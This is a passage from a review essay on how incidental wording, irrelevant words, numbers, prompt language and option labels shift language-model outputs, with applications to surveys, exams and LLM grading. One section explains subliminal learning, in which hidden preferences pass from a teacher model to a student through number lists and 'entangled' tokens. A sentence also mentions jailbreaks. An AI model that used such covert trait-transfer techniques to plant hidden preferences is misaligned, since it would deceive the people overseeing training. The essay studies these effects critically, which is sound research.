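This objection casts doubt on the largest spreads in the earlier work. Sclar and colleagues ranked options by probability. As an alternative, they required the reply to begin with the expected answer, which produced even larger spreads. Hua and colleagues criticise both methods. However, they tested newer, instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show how much of the 76 points would have remained with better scoring.

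Hua and colleagues' own data also show that the choice of template still has some effect. For each of the six sets, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions. The answer was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 for 73% of the questions overall, and for 52% of those from GPQA. At least one template therefore changed the result on about a quarter of the questions, although Hua and colleagues take the overall figure as evidence of stability.

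Fewer than a quarter of the answers were unstable. If each of the questions with mixed results had one odd result among its 12, about 2% of all answers would differ from the majority for their question, rising to about 14% if the results for each split evenly. The human check is therefore consistent with a modest wording effect, much smaller than probability scoring suggested, though it cannot detect a switch from one wrong answer to another.

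### Neutral instructions and factual knowledge

Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, ran a larger test with answers that are hard to misread. They asked 18 open models 16,637 multiple-choice questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Option A was always "I don't know", option B was always "No correct option", and the rest were possible answers. They asked each question with seven neutral versions of the instructions, which had names such as "concise", "conversational" and "official", and kept the question and the order of its options the same.

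Of 108 comparisons, the largest drop and the largest gain both came from the concise instructions. Qwen2.5-14B fell by 26.5 points, from 36.9% correct to 10.4%, while IBM's Granite 3.3 8B rose by 14.8 points, from 22.7% to 37.5%. Granite therefore went from trailing Qwen by 14 points with the standard instructions to leading it by 27 with the concise ones. Sampling error is at most about 0.4 points with this many questions. Because these two results are the extremes, they do not show the effect of a typical rewording.

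Rigid matching cannot explain Granite's gain. The models had to reply with the label of an option, and with the standard instructions no model gave more than 145 invalid replies to the 16,637 questions. Even if the concise instructions had turned all of these into correct answers, accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. It is less clear whether rigid matching explains Qwen's fall, because the maximum of 145 invalid replies applies only to the standard instructions.

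The change in score may not reflect a change in how many questions the models can answer. A model that could answer correctly still scores nothing if it chooses "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B chose this option on most questions and scored 6.6%, below the 8.6% expected from guessing. If short instructions make one model choose it less often and another more often, their scores will move in opposite directions even if each can answer the same questions as before. This would also help explain why the results in *PROOF* differ from the stable results on ARC-Challenge, which has no such option.

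Chetvergov and colleagues also turned reasoning off and limited 16 of the 18 models to a single token, so they measured each model's immediate choice, whereas Hua and colleagues let their models write an answer. Sensitivity in the immediate choice affects anyone who uses a model that way, for instance to label data cheaply, but it may be smaller when a model can explain its answer.

### The language of the prompt

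Translating a prompt changes every word but leaves a simple request much the same. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss in four languages. They made 50 calls per language at temperature 1 and suppressed written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails almost every time in English, Chinese and Spanish, but answered heads 90% of the time in French.

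The table shows the share of heads for three of the models. The last two columns give bias and sensitivity, the measures from the first section. Bias is how far the average share across the four languages is from 50%, and sensitivity is how far each language's share typically is from that average.

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Bias | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
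| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 90% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34% | 52% | 64% | 72% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 32% | 74% | 46% | 28% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Averaged over the languages, Grok and Qwen are close to fair, and 200 flips of a real coin could easily give the same totals. Within a language they are often far from fair. Four sets of 50 fair flips would give a sensitivity of about 0.05, so the figures of 0.13 and 0.15 are too high to be mainly chance. Single entries are less reliable, because the standard error of 50 flips is 7 points. (The text of the study says that Claude always gave the same side in Chinese, while its table puts the 100% in English and 96% in Chinese.)

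Claude's reversal in French may be due more to word order than to the language itself. English, Chinese and Spanish speakers usually name heads first, but the French expression, "pile ou face", puts tails first. If the prompts followed these customs, Claude chose the side named second in all four languages. Repeating the test with the order reversed in each language would show whether word order explains the result.

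The prompt's language affects more than coin flips. When asked in Chinese for an integer from −10 to 10, Kimi K2.5 always gave the same number. In English, its entropy was 73% of the maximum, equivalent to choosing evenly among about nine of the 21 numbers. Across 100 text tasks, all seven models had a lower average entropy in Chinese than in English. The difference was tiny for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and large for Kimi K2.5, whose average was 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese, out of a maximum of 1.

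Changing the labels of the options changed which ones the models preferred, but did not remove the preferences. With Greek letters in place of A to D, Claude chose γ in 86% of calls on one task and Grok chose it in 72%. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models favour γ because it is common in scientific writing. But γ is also the third label, and most of the models chose C, the third letter, when all four options were blank. With meaningless strings as labels, Claude chose the same string in 84% of calls on another task. Such a string is unlikely to be common in scientific writing, so a preference for certain positions is at least as plausible an explanation.

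### Outputs that vary at temperature 0

Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to 0 so that the same prompt would always produce the same answer, but online services do not guarantee this. A server that is handling other requests can add the same numbers in a different order. This changes the rounding slightly, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores. Some of the 500 answers that changed after an extra space might therefore have changed without it. Sending the original prompt twice and counting the differences would test this.

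*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that look at images of a robot and score its progress on an instruction. To check how much the scores vary without rewording, the researchers made ten identical calls for each of 300 pairs of images and instructions. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 between identical calls and 0.52 between paraphrases of the instruction. This is about a 33-fold difference in variance, so variation between identical calls could account for very little of the variation between paraphrases.

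Studies with a single call per wording cannot make this separation. *Brittlebench* (2026) sets out the full calculation for answers marked right ($Y=1$) or wrong ($Y=0$), where $D$ is the question, $P$ the wording and $R$ the run:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_D\!\big(E[Y\mid D]\big)+E_D\!\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(E[Y\mid D,P])\big]+E_{D,P}\!\big[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big]$$

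The first term reflects how difficult the questions are, the second reflects the effect of wording, and the third reflects variation between runs. With only one run per wording, the second and third terms cannot be separated, so *Brittlebench* treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

Counting changed answers at temperature 0 misrepresents the size of a rewording's effect, even if the model is perfectly repeatable. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, each one token long. A rewording that lowers the probability of one answer from 51% to 49% changes every reply. A rewording that lowers it from 95% to 55% changes no replies, although it has a much larger effect on the model. The count therefore depends on how often the model is near a tie as well as on how strongly the wording affects it.

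*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the effect of wording with sampling noise. It measures the wording effect as the standard deviation over 30 versions of a prompt at temperature 0, and the noise as the standard deviation over ten repeated samples of one version. Results at temperature 0 can exaggerate or hide a shift in the underlying probabilities, so the ratio of the two standard deviations does not measure how much the wording shifts the distribution a user would sample from. Sampling every version several times at the same temperature would make the two comparable.

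Rewording a prompt should change a model's answer probabilities less when the model is confident. If a rewording adds 0.5 to the gap between two logits, an answer with a probability of 50% rises to 62%, but one at 98% rises only to 98.8%. Results in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) fit this pattern. On rephrased yes/no questions, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no", while Llama 3.1 was closer to an even split.

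### Rewordings that change the question

A change in the answers between two prompts is a fault only if both prompts ask for the same thing. Salinas and Morstatter also tested jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety rules. Two of these made about 90% of ChatGPT's replies invalid, mostly because it refused to answer. Jailbreaks give the model new instructions, so this result is not evidence about incidental wording.

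A prompt that leaves the output format open lets the model explain its choice, which may change the answer. Asking for a list containing only a label discourages an explanation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. By that standard, the extra spaces and greetings test the effect of incidental wording, but the change from free text to JSON does not.

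The neutral instructions in *PROOF* raise the same problem. One version invites the model to abstain, and a sensible model might then say "I don't know" more often. Both ends of the reported range came from the concise version, so leaving out the version that invites abstention would not narrow it. Chetvergov and colleagues treated two further versions separately because those versions named a wrong option as correct. These lowered accuracy by up to 33.2 points, but a false hint is misleading evidence, and a model could have some reason to take it into account.

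Sometimes the researcher wants to know whether a real difference between two prompts matters. Suppose an auditor changes a patient's sex in a medical question and the advice changes. A harmless paraphrase might have changed it just as much. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests for this by making both changes to each prompt and calculating

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's output distribution for the original prompt, $p_i'$ is the distribution after the change of interest, $p_i''$ is the distribution after the neutral change, and $d$ measures the difference between two distributions. The change of interest has a demonstrable effect of its own only if the average $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero. The result depends on which neutral change is used, because a typo usually shifts the output less than a full paraphrase does. When the change of interest is the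 patient's sex, the fairest comparison would be another edit of about the same size in the same part of the prompt.

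## Experiments that add an irrelevant word or number

Adding an unrelated word to a prompt makes it possible to predict how the answer would change if the word had any influence. If a prompt mentions koalas before asking about a man's favourite food, for example, the answer should shift towards something associated with koalas. Rewording a prompt can also show that an answer depends on incidental wording, but it rarely allows such a prediction. A shift in the predicted direction is harder to attribute to chance than an unpredicted change.

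### Koalas and eucalyptus

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, called this effect semantic leakage. When they gave GPT-4o the text "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", it continued with "eucalyptus leaves". After "He likes yellow. He works as a", it wrote "school bus driver".

They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the unrelated word. For the koala prompt, the control was "His favorite food is". A program then measured how close in meaning each answer was to "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the answer to the prompt with the added word is closer, 0 if the control's answer is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The leak rate is the average score. If the added word had no influence, either answer would be equally likely to be closer, and the leak rate would be 50%.

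Gonen and colleagues tested 13 GPT and Llama models at four temperatures from 0 to 1.5, usually with ten answers per prompt. They repeated the scoring with three measures of similarity. The table gives the leak rates, in percent, for seven of the models.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
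| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 64.9 | 72.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

All 13 models were above 50% on all three measures. Even if all the answers to a prompt counted as a single observation, a rate of 75% over 109 prompts would be about five standard errors above chance.

The leak rate counts how often answers move towards the added word, not how far. Suppose the word determines the answer in a share $s$ of pairs and has no effect on the rest, half of which still score 1 by luck. The leak rate is then

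$$L = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

so $s = 2L - 1$. On this reading, GPT-4o's 76.9% means that the word took over in 54% of pairs, while its 85.0% on the OpenAI measure means 70%. But a slight nudge in every pair could produce the same rates. The measures also disagree widely about GPT-4, so leak rates are comparable only when researchers calculate them in the same way.

As a check, two people who did not know the purpose of the study judged which answer, if either, was more closely related to the added word. Based on their judgements, Llama 3 70B Instruct had a leak rate of 66.7%, a little below the automatic figures.

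For the Llama models, leakage was highest at temperature 0 and generally fell as the temperature rose, as one would expect if the leaked answer is often the model's most likely one. The GPT models showed no clear trend.

The effect of model size is uncertain. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) tested whether smaller models leak less, and *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites it as finding that larger models leak more. In the table, the leak rate of Llama 2 70B is higher than that of the 7B version on one measure and lower on another.

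Gonen and colleagues chose prompts that seemed likely to leak, so their rates do not measure how often leakage occurs in ordinary use. But they also found leakage in more natural requests. When asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, and its story about a child named Coral took place by the sea.

### When the word describes someone else

One defence of the models is that a human reader would also assume the koalas mattered, since otherwise nobody would have mentioned them. Someone who likes yellow might also be slightly more likely to enjoy driving a yellow bus.

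Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by attributing the preference to another person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They used 246 concepts and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models. Leak rates stayed well above 50% in all nine models, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. The models are therefore doing more than inferring what one person is like. A weaker form of the defence still holds, because two adjacent sentences suggest some connection even when they describe different people.

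This defence is weaker when the prompt forbids the concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that models told to avoid a concept rarely mentioned it, but their answers were still closer to it in meaning than answers to prompts that didn't include it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a passing mention can trigger a gender stereotype. They used 124 concepts with a male or female association, such as a hardware store or a cosmetics store, and asked for the likely gender of "someone" who had either shopped at the store or walked past it. Shopping at a cosmetics store is some evidence that a person is female, but walking past one is hardly any evidence. Yet passing mentions of female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, a passing mention shifted the answers 73% as much as direct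 involvement did.

The token probabilities of the four base models moved in the same way. A passing mention shifted the odds between female words such as "She" and male words such as "He" towards the stereotype by a factor of about 1.9 (0.66 in log odds), and direct involvement by a factor of about 2.2.

The control sentence for walking past a store was "Someone was walking down the street", which differs from the test sentence in more than the type of store. Neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the odds towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23 on the same scale, so part of the shift for female-associated concepts is unrelated to the stereotype. This offset does not affect the 0.66, because it increases the effect of female-associated concepts and reduces the effect of male-associated ones by the same amount.

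### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen (the anchor). *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) separates two kinds of test. In semantic priming, the model sees the anchor in one step of a conversation and gives its estimate in the next. In the classic version, people first say whether the true value is above or below the anchor, which can make the anchor look like a hint. In numerical priming, the prompt includes a number that is obviously unrelated to the question.

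A natural way to express the size of the effect is to divide the change in the average estimate by the distance between the two anchors:

$$A = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}$$

*Bias by Necessity* (2026), for example, asks for the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica with an anchor of either 15°F or 85°F. If a model's average estimates were 50°F and 64°F, $A$ would be 14/70, or 0.2. A value of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

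Early evidence was mixed. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 saw an anchor number, either from 10 to 29 or from 71 to 90, and then estimated the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters. The anchor made little difference in two of the four versions of the prompt, and in the other two, larger anchors led to smaller estimates.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that GPT-4's and GPT-4o's answers to many questions shifted toward high or low hints. According to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect*, those hints were facts and expert opinions. An expert's figure is a good reason to revise an estimate, so these shifts are weak evidence that irrelevant numbers affect answers.

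*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) calculated the expected estimates of six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. Higher anchors generally raised the estimates, but by very different amounts, and sometimes lowered them for Llama 2. The paper includes a comparison with people only as historical context. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a single question, while the model figures combine several. A proper comparison would give people and models the same questions and anchors.

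More recent models also respond to numbers they are shown, though these numbers aren't always irrelevant. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded texts with or without details of an earlier evaluation, including its score. Seven gave lower grades when they had these details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell furthest, by 0.71 points on average. In standard deviations of each model's grades, the effect ranged from 0.09 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B. The added text contained more than the score, so the study can't isolate the score's effect. A grader might also have reason to consider an earlier evaluation.

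Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the influence of irrelevant numbers, called anchors, inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions in which one wrong option matched the anchor. They measured the gap between the logits of the correct option and the anchor's option, then estimated which connections in the network contributed to it. The connections that carried the effect of low anchors largely carried the effect of high anchors too, which suggests that numbers in the prompt affect the answer through a general route.

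### Owls and the number 087

An anchor influences a numerical answer. In some reported experiments, a number in the prompt even changed which animal a model named as its favourite.

The idea came from research on subliminal learning, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls, for instance, and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a "student", usually a copy of the same model, on the lists. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention owls.

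Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, found that a prompt could have a similar effect without any training. They told Qwen2.5-7B to love owls, asked for its favourite animal and looked for the numbers with the highest probability of appearing as the answer. These probabilities were tiny, but 087 stood out. When they then told the model to love the number 087, "owl", which had started at 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. With "You love the number 23", the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

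Their explanation is that "owl" and "087" are entangled in the model's output layer. Each token $i$ has a fixed output vector $u_i$, and its logit is the product of this vector and the network's final state $h$:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h$$

Suppose telling the model to love owls adds $\alpha u_{\text{owl}}$ to the final state. The logit of 087 then changes by $\alpha\, u_{087} \cdot u_{\text{owl}}$, so it rises if the two vectors point in similar directions. A model has tens of thousands of tokens, but its output vectors have only a few thousand dimensions. The vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so the logits of some unrelated tokens must rise and fall together.

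Readers of *It's Owl in the Numbers* on the forum LessWrong objected that the post never compared the vectors. One added that crowding alone implies very little overlap, since random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If "owl" and "087" overlap much more than that, training must have brought them together. The output vectors also can explain, at most, why 087 becomes more likely when the model is about to write "owl". In the reversed test, the number appears earlier in the prompt, and its influence has to pass through the network's layers to affect the answer.

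### How much the output vectors explain

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether a number in the prompt raises an animal's probability more when the two have similar vectors. Across 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in Llama 3.1, the average correlation between similarity and the increase in probability was only 0.19 in the 8B model and 0.11 in the 70B model, so similarity explained roughly 4% and 1% of the variation.

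The link between animals and numbers was also far from symmetrical. Numbers that became more likely when the model was prompted to love an animal were only slightly better than other numbers at making that animal more likely when the prompt was reversed, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. Striking pairs such as 23 and "cat" are therefore not typical.

Velmurugan also tested where in the network the number takes effect. He ran two prompts containing different numbers, stopped partway through the layers and copied the network's state at the answer position from one run into the other. If the final animal scores followed the copied state, that state already carried the number's influence. Halfway through the 70B model, the scores mostly followed it, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean they followed it completely. At the same relative depth in the 8B model, the coefficient was 0.04.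 In the larger model, much of the number's influence therefore reaches the answer position long before the output vectors are used.

*The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025), a post on a personal blog, reports an even weaker link. Across 56 animals, the correlation between the overlap of the vectors and the size of the effect was 0.07. The animals' numbers had an effect for 16 of 20 animals in an instruction-tuned model and for none in its base model. The two models had almost identical output vectors, so the vectors alone can't explain the effect.

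Chauhan also objects to reporting the effect as a ratio. Hamsters became 3,363 times as likely after the right number, but a rise from 0.0001% to 0.34% would give about that ratio, and hamsters would still be a very rare answer. Chauhan attributes 78% of the variation in effects to this inflation of ratios for rare tokens. That figure is doubtful, because the whole regression behind it explains only 73% of it.

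Choosing the most extreme numbers can also exaggerate how unusual they are. *Was it owl a dream*, a small study that its author calls inconclusive, found that telling a model to love peacocks raised the logits of all numbers by around 9. The supposedly entangled numbers could be those at the upper end of ordinary variation around this shared rise.

The output vectors seem to matter somewhat during training. When Zur and colleagues prevented the teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5%, which should remove most entangled numbers, subliminal learning of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement contributed to learning from number lists but was not the main cause.

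Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on whole lists rather than single numbers. A reader of *It's Owl in the Numbers* quoted a test from the original research on subliminal learning. Shuffling the numbers drastically reduced the effect, even though the data still contained the same numbers. Hu and colleagues argue that, in theory, a large enough set of lists identifies the teacher's entire prompt. Their method recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

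### Separating meaning from tokens

A number that seems unrelated to an animal may still be connected to it through meaning. Readers on LessWrong proposed that 747 could be linked to eagles through the aircraft, and 121 to owls because a snowy owl appears on plate 121 of a book about American birds. Another noted that 087 looks a little like "OWL". *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) checks number lists for links to cats, such as 9, for their nine lives, and 99 97 116, the computer codes for the letters of "cat". A model could have learned even the far-fetched links from text.

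Semantic leakage gives better evidence of influence through meaning, because it persists when prompts are translated. Gonen and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese and Hebrew, and also made versions that began in one of these languages and ended in English. In these four conditions, human judges found leak rates between 70.6% and 78.4% for GPT-4o, about the same as in English. Translation changes the tokens but keeps the meaning, so the effect can't depend on particular English tokens. However, it can depend on the meaning of a single word rather than the whole sentence. For example, GPT-4o continued a sentence about a woman who "got cold feet" by saying that she hurt her ankle the next day.

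The corresponding test for entanglement would replace "23" with "twenty-three". If the preference for cats disappeared, the tokens would be the more likely cause. Velmurugan's results for two small Qwen3 models come close to such a test, because these models split numbers into separate digits. For three-digit numbers, the correlation between the two directions of the effect was about −0.05 in both models. But the Qwen3 models also differ from Llama in many other ways.

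Results from the same models show why a control number needs as many digits as the number it is compared with. When Velmurugan averaged the scores per token and pooled numbers of one, two and three digits, the correlations became positive, at 0.10 and 0.23. The positive correlations disappeared within each length, so they came from differences between short and long numbers rather than from links between particular numbers and animals.

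For words, the control should keep the added sentence and change only the word of interest. The koala control drops the whole sentence, so its leak rate may include the effect of mentioning any animal. "He likes tigers" would be a better control, since the answer should then be closer to koalas only if koalas in particular had an influence. (Chen and colleagues describe a control that replaces "koalas" with "animals", but the examples they print leave the sentence out.)

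The presence of extra text can have a larger effect than its content. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models with no earlier message from the user, with a neutral message, and with one that showed biased reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's average bias score was 0.350 without a message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a neutral message therefore raised the score by 0.086, and making the message biased lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, the 0.051 difference between a biased message and no message would have looked like an effect of the biased content. The scores are averages of absolute values, so part of the rise could come from answers that became more erratic rather than more biased.

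## Tests in practical tasks: surveys, exams, scoring and stated preferences

People use language models to imitate survey respondents, write exams, grade texts and compare job applicants. A model that favours certain outcomes in one of these tasks can change a result that somebody relies on.

### Simulated surveys

Social scientists sometimes replace survey respondents with a language model, a method called silicon sampling. They describe an invented person, or persona, in the prompt and have the model answer as that person would. They then pool the answers of many personas to estimate public opinion.

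Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five graded answers. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas whose race, sex, age, education, income and party followed the combinations found among real respondents. Each persona answered each question once. The average total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of pooled answers and real answers was 0.46.

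Each persona's answers hardly varied across repeated calls. GPT-4o answered 50 times for each of 100 pairings of a persona and a question. It gave the same answer every time for 57 of the pairings, and more than 90% of the time for 80 of them.

A persona with six traits stands for everyone who shares those traits, and those people don't all agree. Giving the same answer every time can therefore misrepresent them, even though a single real person might be that consistent. If 60% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement, and the model always gives each group's most common answer, the simulated survey will show 100% agreement when the true figure is between 55% and 60%.

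More realistic personas did not help. When Jang and colleagues copied the traits of people who had answered each question, the error was 0.48, not significantly different from 0.46.

Asking for the whole distribution worked much better. GPT-4o estimated what share of the population would give each answer, using one call per question and no personas, and the error fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, the error averaged 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. Three open models also did better with this method on 24 other Pew questions, though by less (for one of them, the error was 0.20 instead of 0.30). Pew publishes its results, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and the advantage could be smaller for new questions.

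A description of the population does not help a researcher who needs an answer from each simulated person. For this case, Jang and colleagues used the changes to option order, phrasing and persona position that had raised the entropy of GPT-4o's answers. The error fell by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36.

That improvement is hard to interpret, because adding noise can also reduce the error of answers that are too concentrated. Suppose the real answers to a question split 30/30/20/15/5. A model that always gives the same one of the two most common answers has a TV of 0.70, while one that picks an answer at random has a TV of only 0.20. Jang and colleagues cite *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), which found that just reordering the options shifts the answers towards an even split. A model that chose purely by position would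 behave this way, since shuffling would spread its answers evenly whatever the question was.

Some of the added variety seems to reflect real opinion. Across 50 questions, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas had a correlation of 0.57 with the real gap when the prompt was fixed and 0.68 when it varied. The gap had the right direction for 64% of the questions with the fixed prompt and 76% with varied prompts, a difference of only six questions. But raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the error by nearly as much per unit of added entropy as varying the prompt did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from spreading the answers out.

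### Exams and image descriptions

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the test of 15 distributions, also set two practical tasks in which the prompt stated the target distribution, unlike in a simulated survey.

In one test, six models each wrote 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions in independent calls. The prompt told them to place the right answer at A, B, C or D at random, with equal chances, but all six clearly failed to do so. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 54.6% of the right answers at C and only 4.5% at A. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. A student who knew no medicine could score 54.6% on GPT-OSS-120B's exam by always answering C. A program can easily fix this by shuffling the options after the model has written them.

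In the other task, the models wrote 1,000 descriptions for an image generator, each of a person wearing a coat. The prompt gave target distributions for gender and race, based on US census figures, as well as for height and seven coat colours.

| Model | Men | White | Hispanic | Asian | Standard deviation of height | Most common coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 41.8% | 0.0% | 33.5% | 3.0 cm | green, 54% |
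| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4% | 54.5% | 6.0% | 28.5% | 5.6 cm | green, 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 57.2% | 27.1% | 4.9% | 3.9 cm | red, 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 70.5% | 6.5% | 17.0% | 0.9 cm | green, 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 51.3% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 1.5 cm | green, 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 45.0% | 10.3% | 29.1% | 3.9 cm | red, 54% |
| Target | 49.5% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 6.5% | 10.0 cm | 14.3% each |

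The errors varied by model rather than all following one stereotype. GPT-4o described mostly men, while Llama 4 Scout described almost only women. GPT-4o also described no Hispanic people and five times as many Asian people as the prompt asked for. A model could do well on one attribute and badly on another. Qwen3-32B came close to the target for race, with a TV of about 0.07, but 71% of the people it described were women.

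Race varied more from call to call than one might expect, given that GPT-4o nearly always gave the most likely option when choosing among a few letters or numbers. This may be because other details of the description came first and differed between runs, which would change the probabilities for race. The shares also can't show whether the attributes combine properly. For example, a collection could have the right number of women and the right mix of coat colours even if every woman wore a red coat.

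### Preferred scores

Developers often have a language model grade texts, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. If the model favours certain numbers, its grades will partly reflect that preference. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to measure the preference separately and subtract it.

They asked the grading model for a random number on the same scale, using ten wordings of the request, and read the probability of each number. The average, $P_{\text{random}}(y)$, shows how strongly the model prefers each score $y$ when there is nothing to grade. They compared it with the even distribution $U(y)$ and added a correction to the logit $\ell(y)$ of each score:

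$$\tilde{P}(y) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\ell(y) + \lambda\,[\log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)]\big)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the correction and was chosen using texts that people had already graded. At $\lambda = 1$, the correction is the same division as in the "N/A" correction for GPT-3, except that a request for a random number replaces the empty input.

Suppose a model assigns a text a 60% probability of scoring 3 and a 40% probability of scoring 4, and picks 3 four times as often as 4 when asked for a random number. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the odds of 3 over 4 fall from 1.5 to $1.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.75$, so the probabilities become 43% and 57%. Asato and colleagues use the probability-weighted average as the final grade, which rises from 3.40 to 3.57.

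The preferred numbers varied among the five open models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus (a model trained for grading) favoured the highest scores, while Gemma 2 favoured both ends of the scale. Qwen2.5 and Mistral tended to choose 1. The preferences also changed when the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead of starting at 0, and when the grading instructions came before the request for a random number.

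The table shows the average rank correlation between the models' grades and people's. The last column is for the version that includes the grading instructions.

| Task | No correction | "N/A" correction | Random number | Random number with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
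| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

The older "N/A" correction did better than Asato and colleagues' method on two of the four tasks, although they conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones. On sentence similarity, most of their method's gain came from one model, Llama 3.1, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average of the other four models rose only from 0.755 to 0.776, compared with 0.773 under the "N/A" correction.

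The idea can fail, as the helpfulness task shows. Four of the models gave most replies a 3, although people gave 4 most often. The models seldom chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability to judge helpfulness. Whatever the cause, the number a model overuses when grading can differ from the one it favours when choosing at random.

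The correction also depends on choosing $\lambda$ well. Raising the maximum allowed value from 1 to 10 lowered the average correlation on summaries from 0.380 to 0.314 for the version with instructions, because the best value on the tuning texts was often wrong for the rest.

Some graders compare two replies instead of scoring one. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the phrasing or the labels could shift that share by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Arbitrary labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points but often did not eliminate it. The preference matters most when a developer compares two systems and always presents them in the same order, because one system then gets the whole advantage.

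### Choices said to be random

When the prompt gives no good reason to prefer either option, a model sometimes writes that it will choose at random. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (*To Compare, or Not to Compare*, 2026) tested whether such choices were random. Their prompts forced ten open models to choose between two options, such as Mary and James for a job as a maths teacher, without the information needed to decide.

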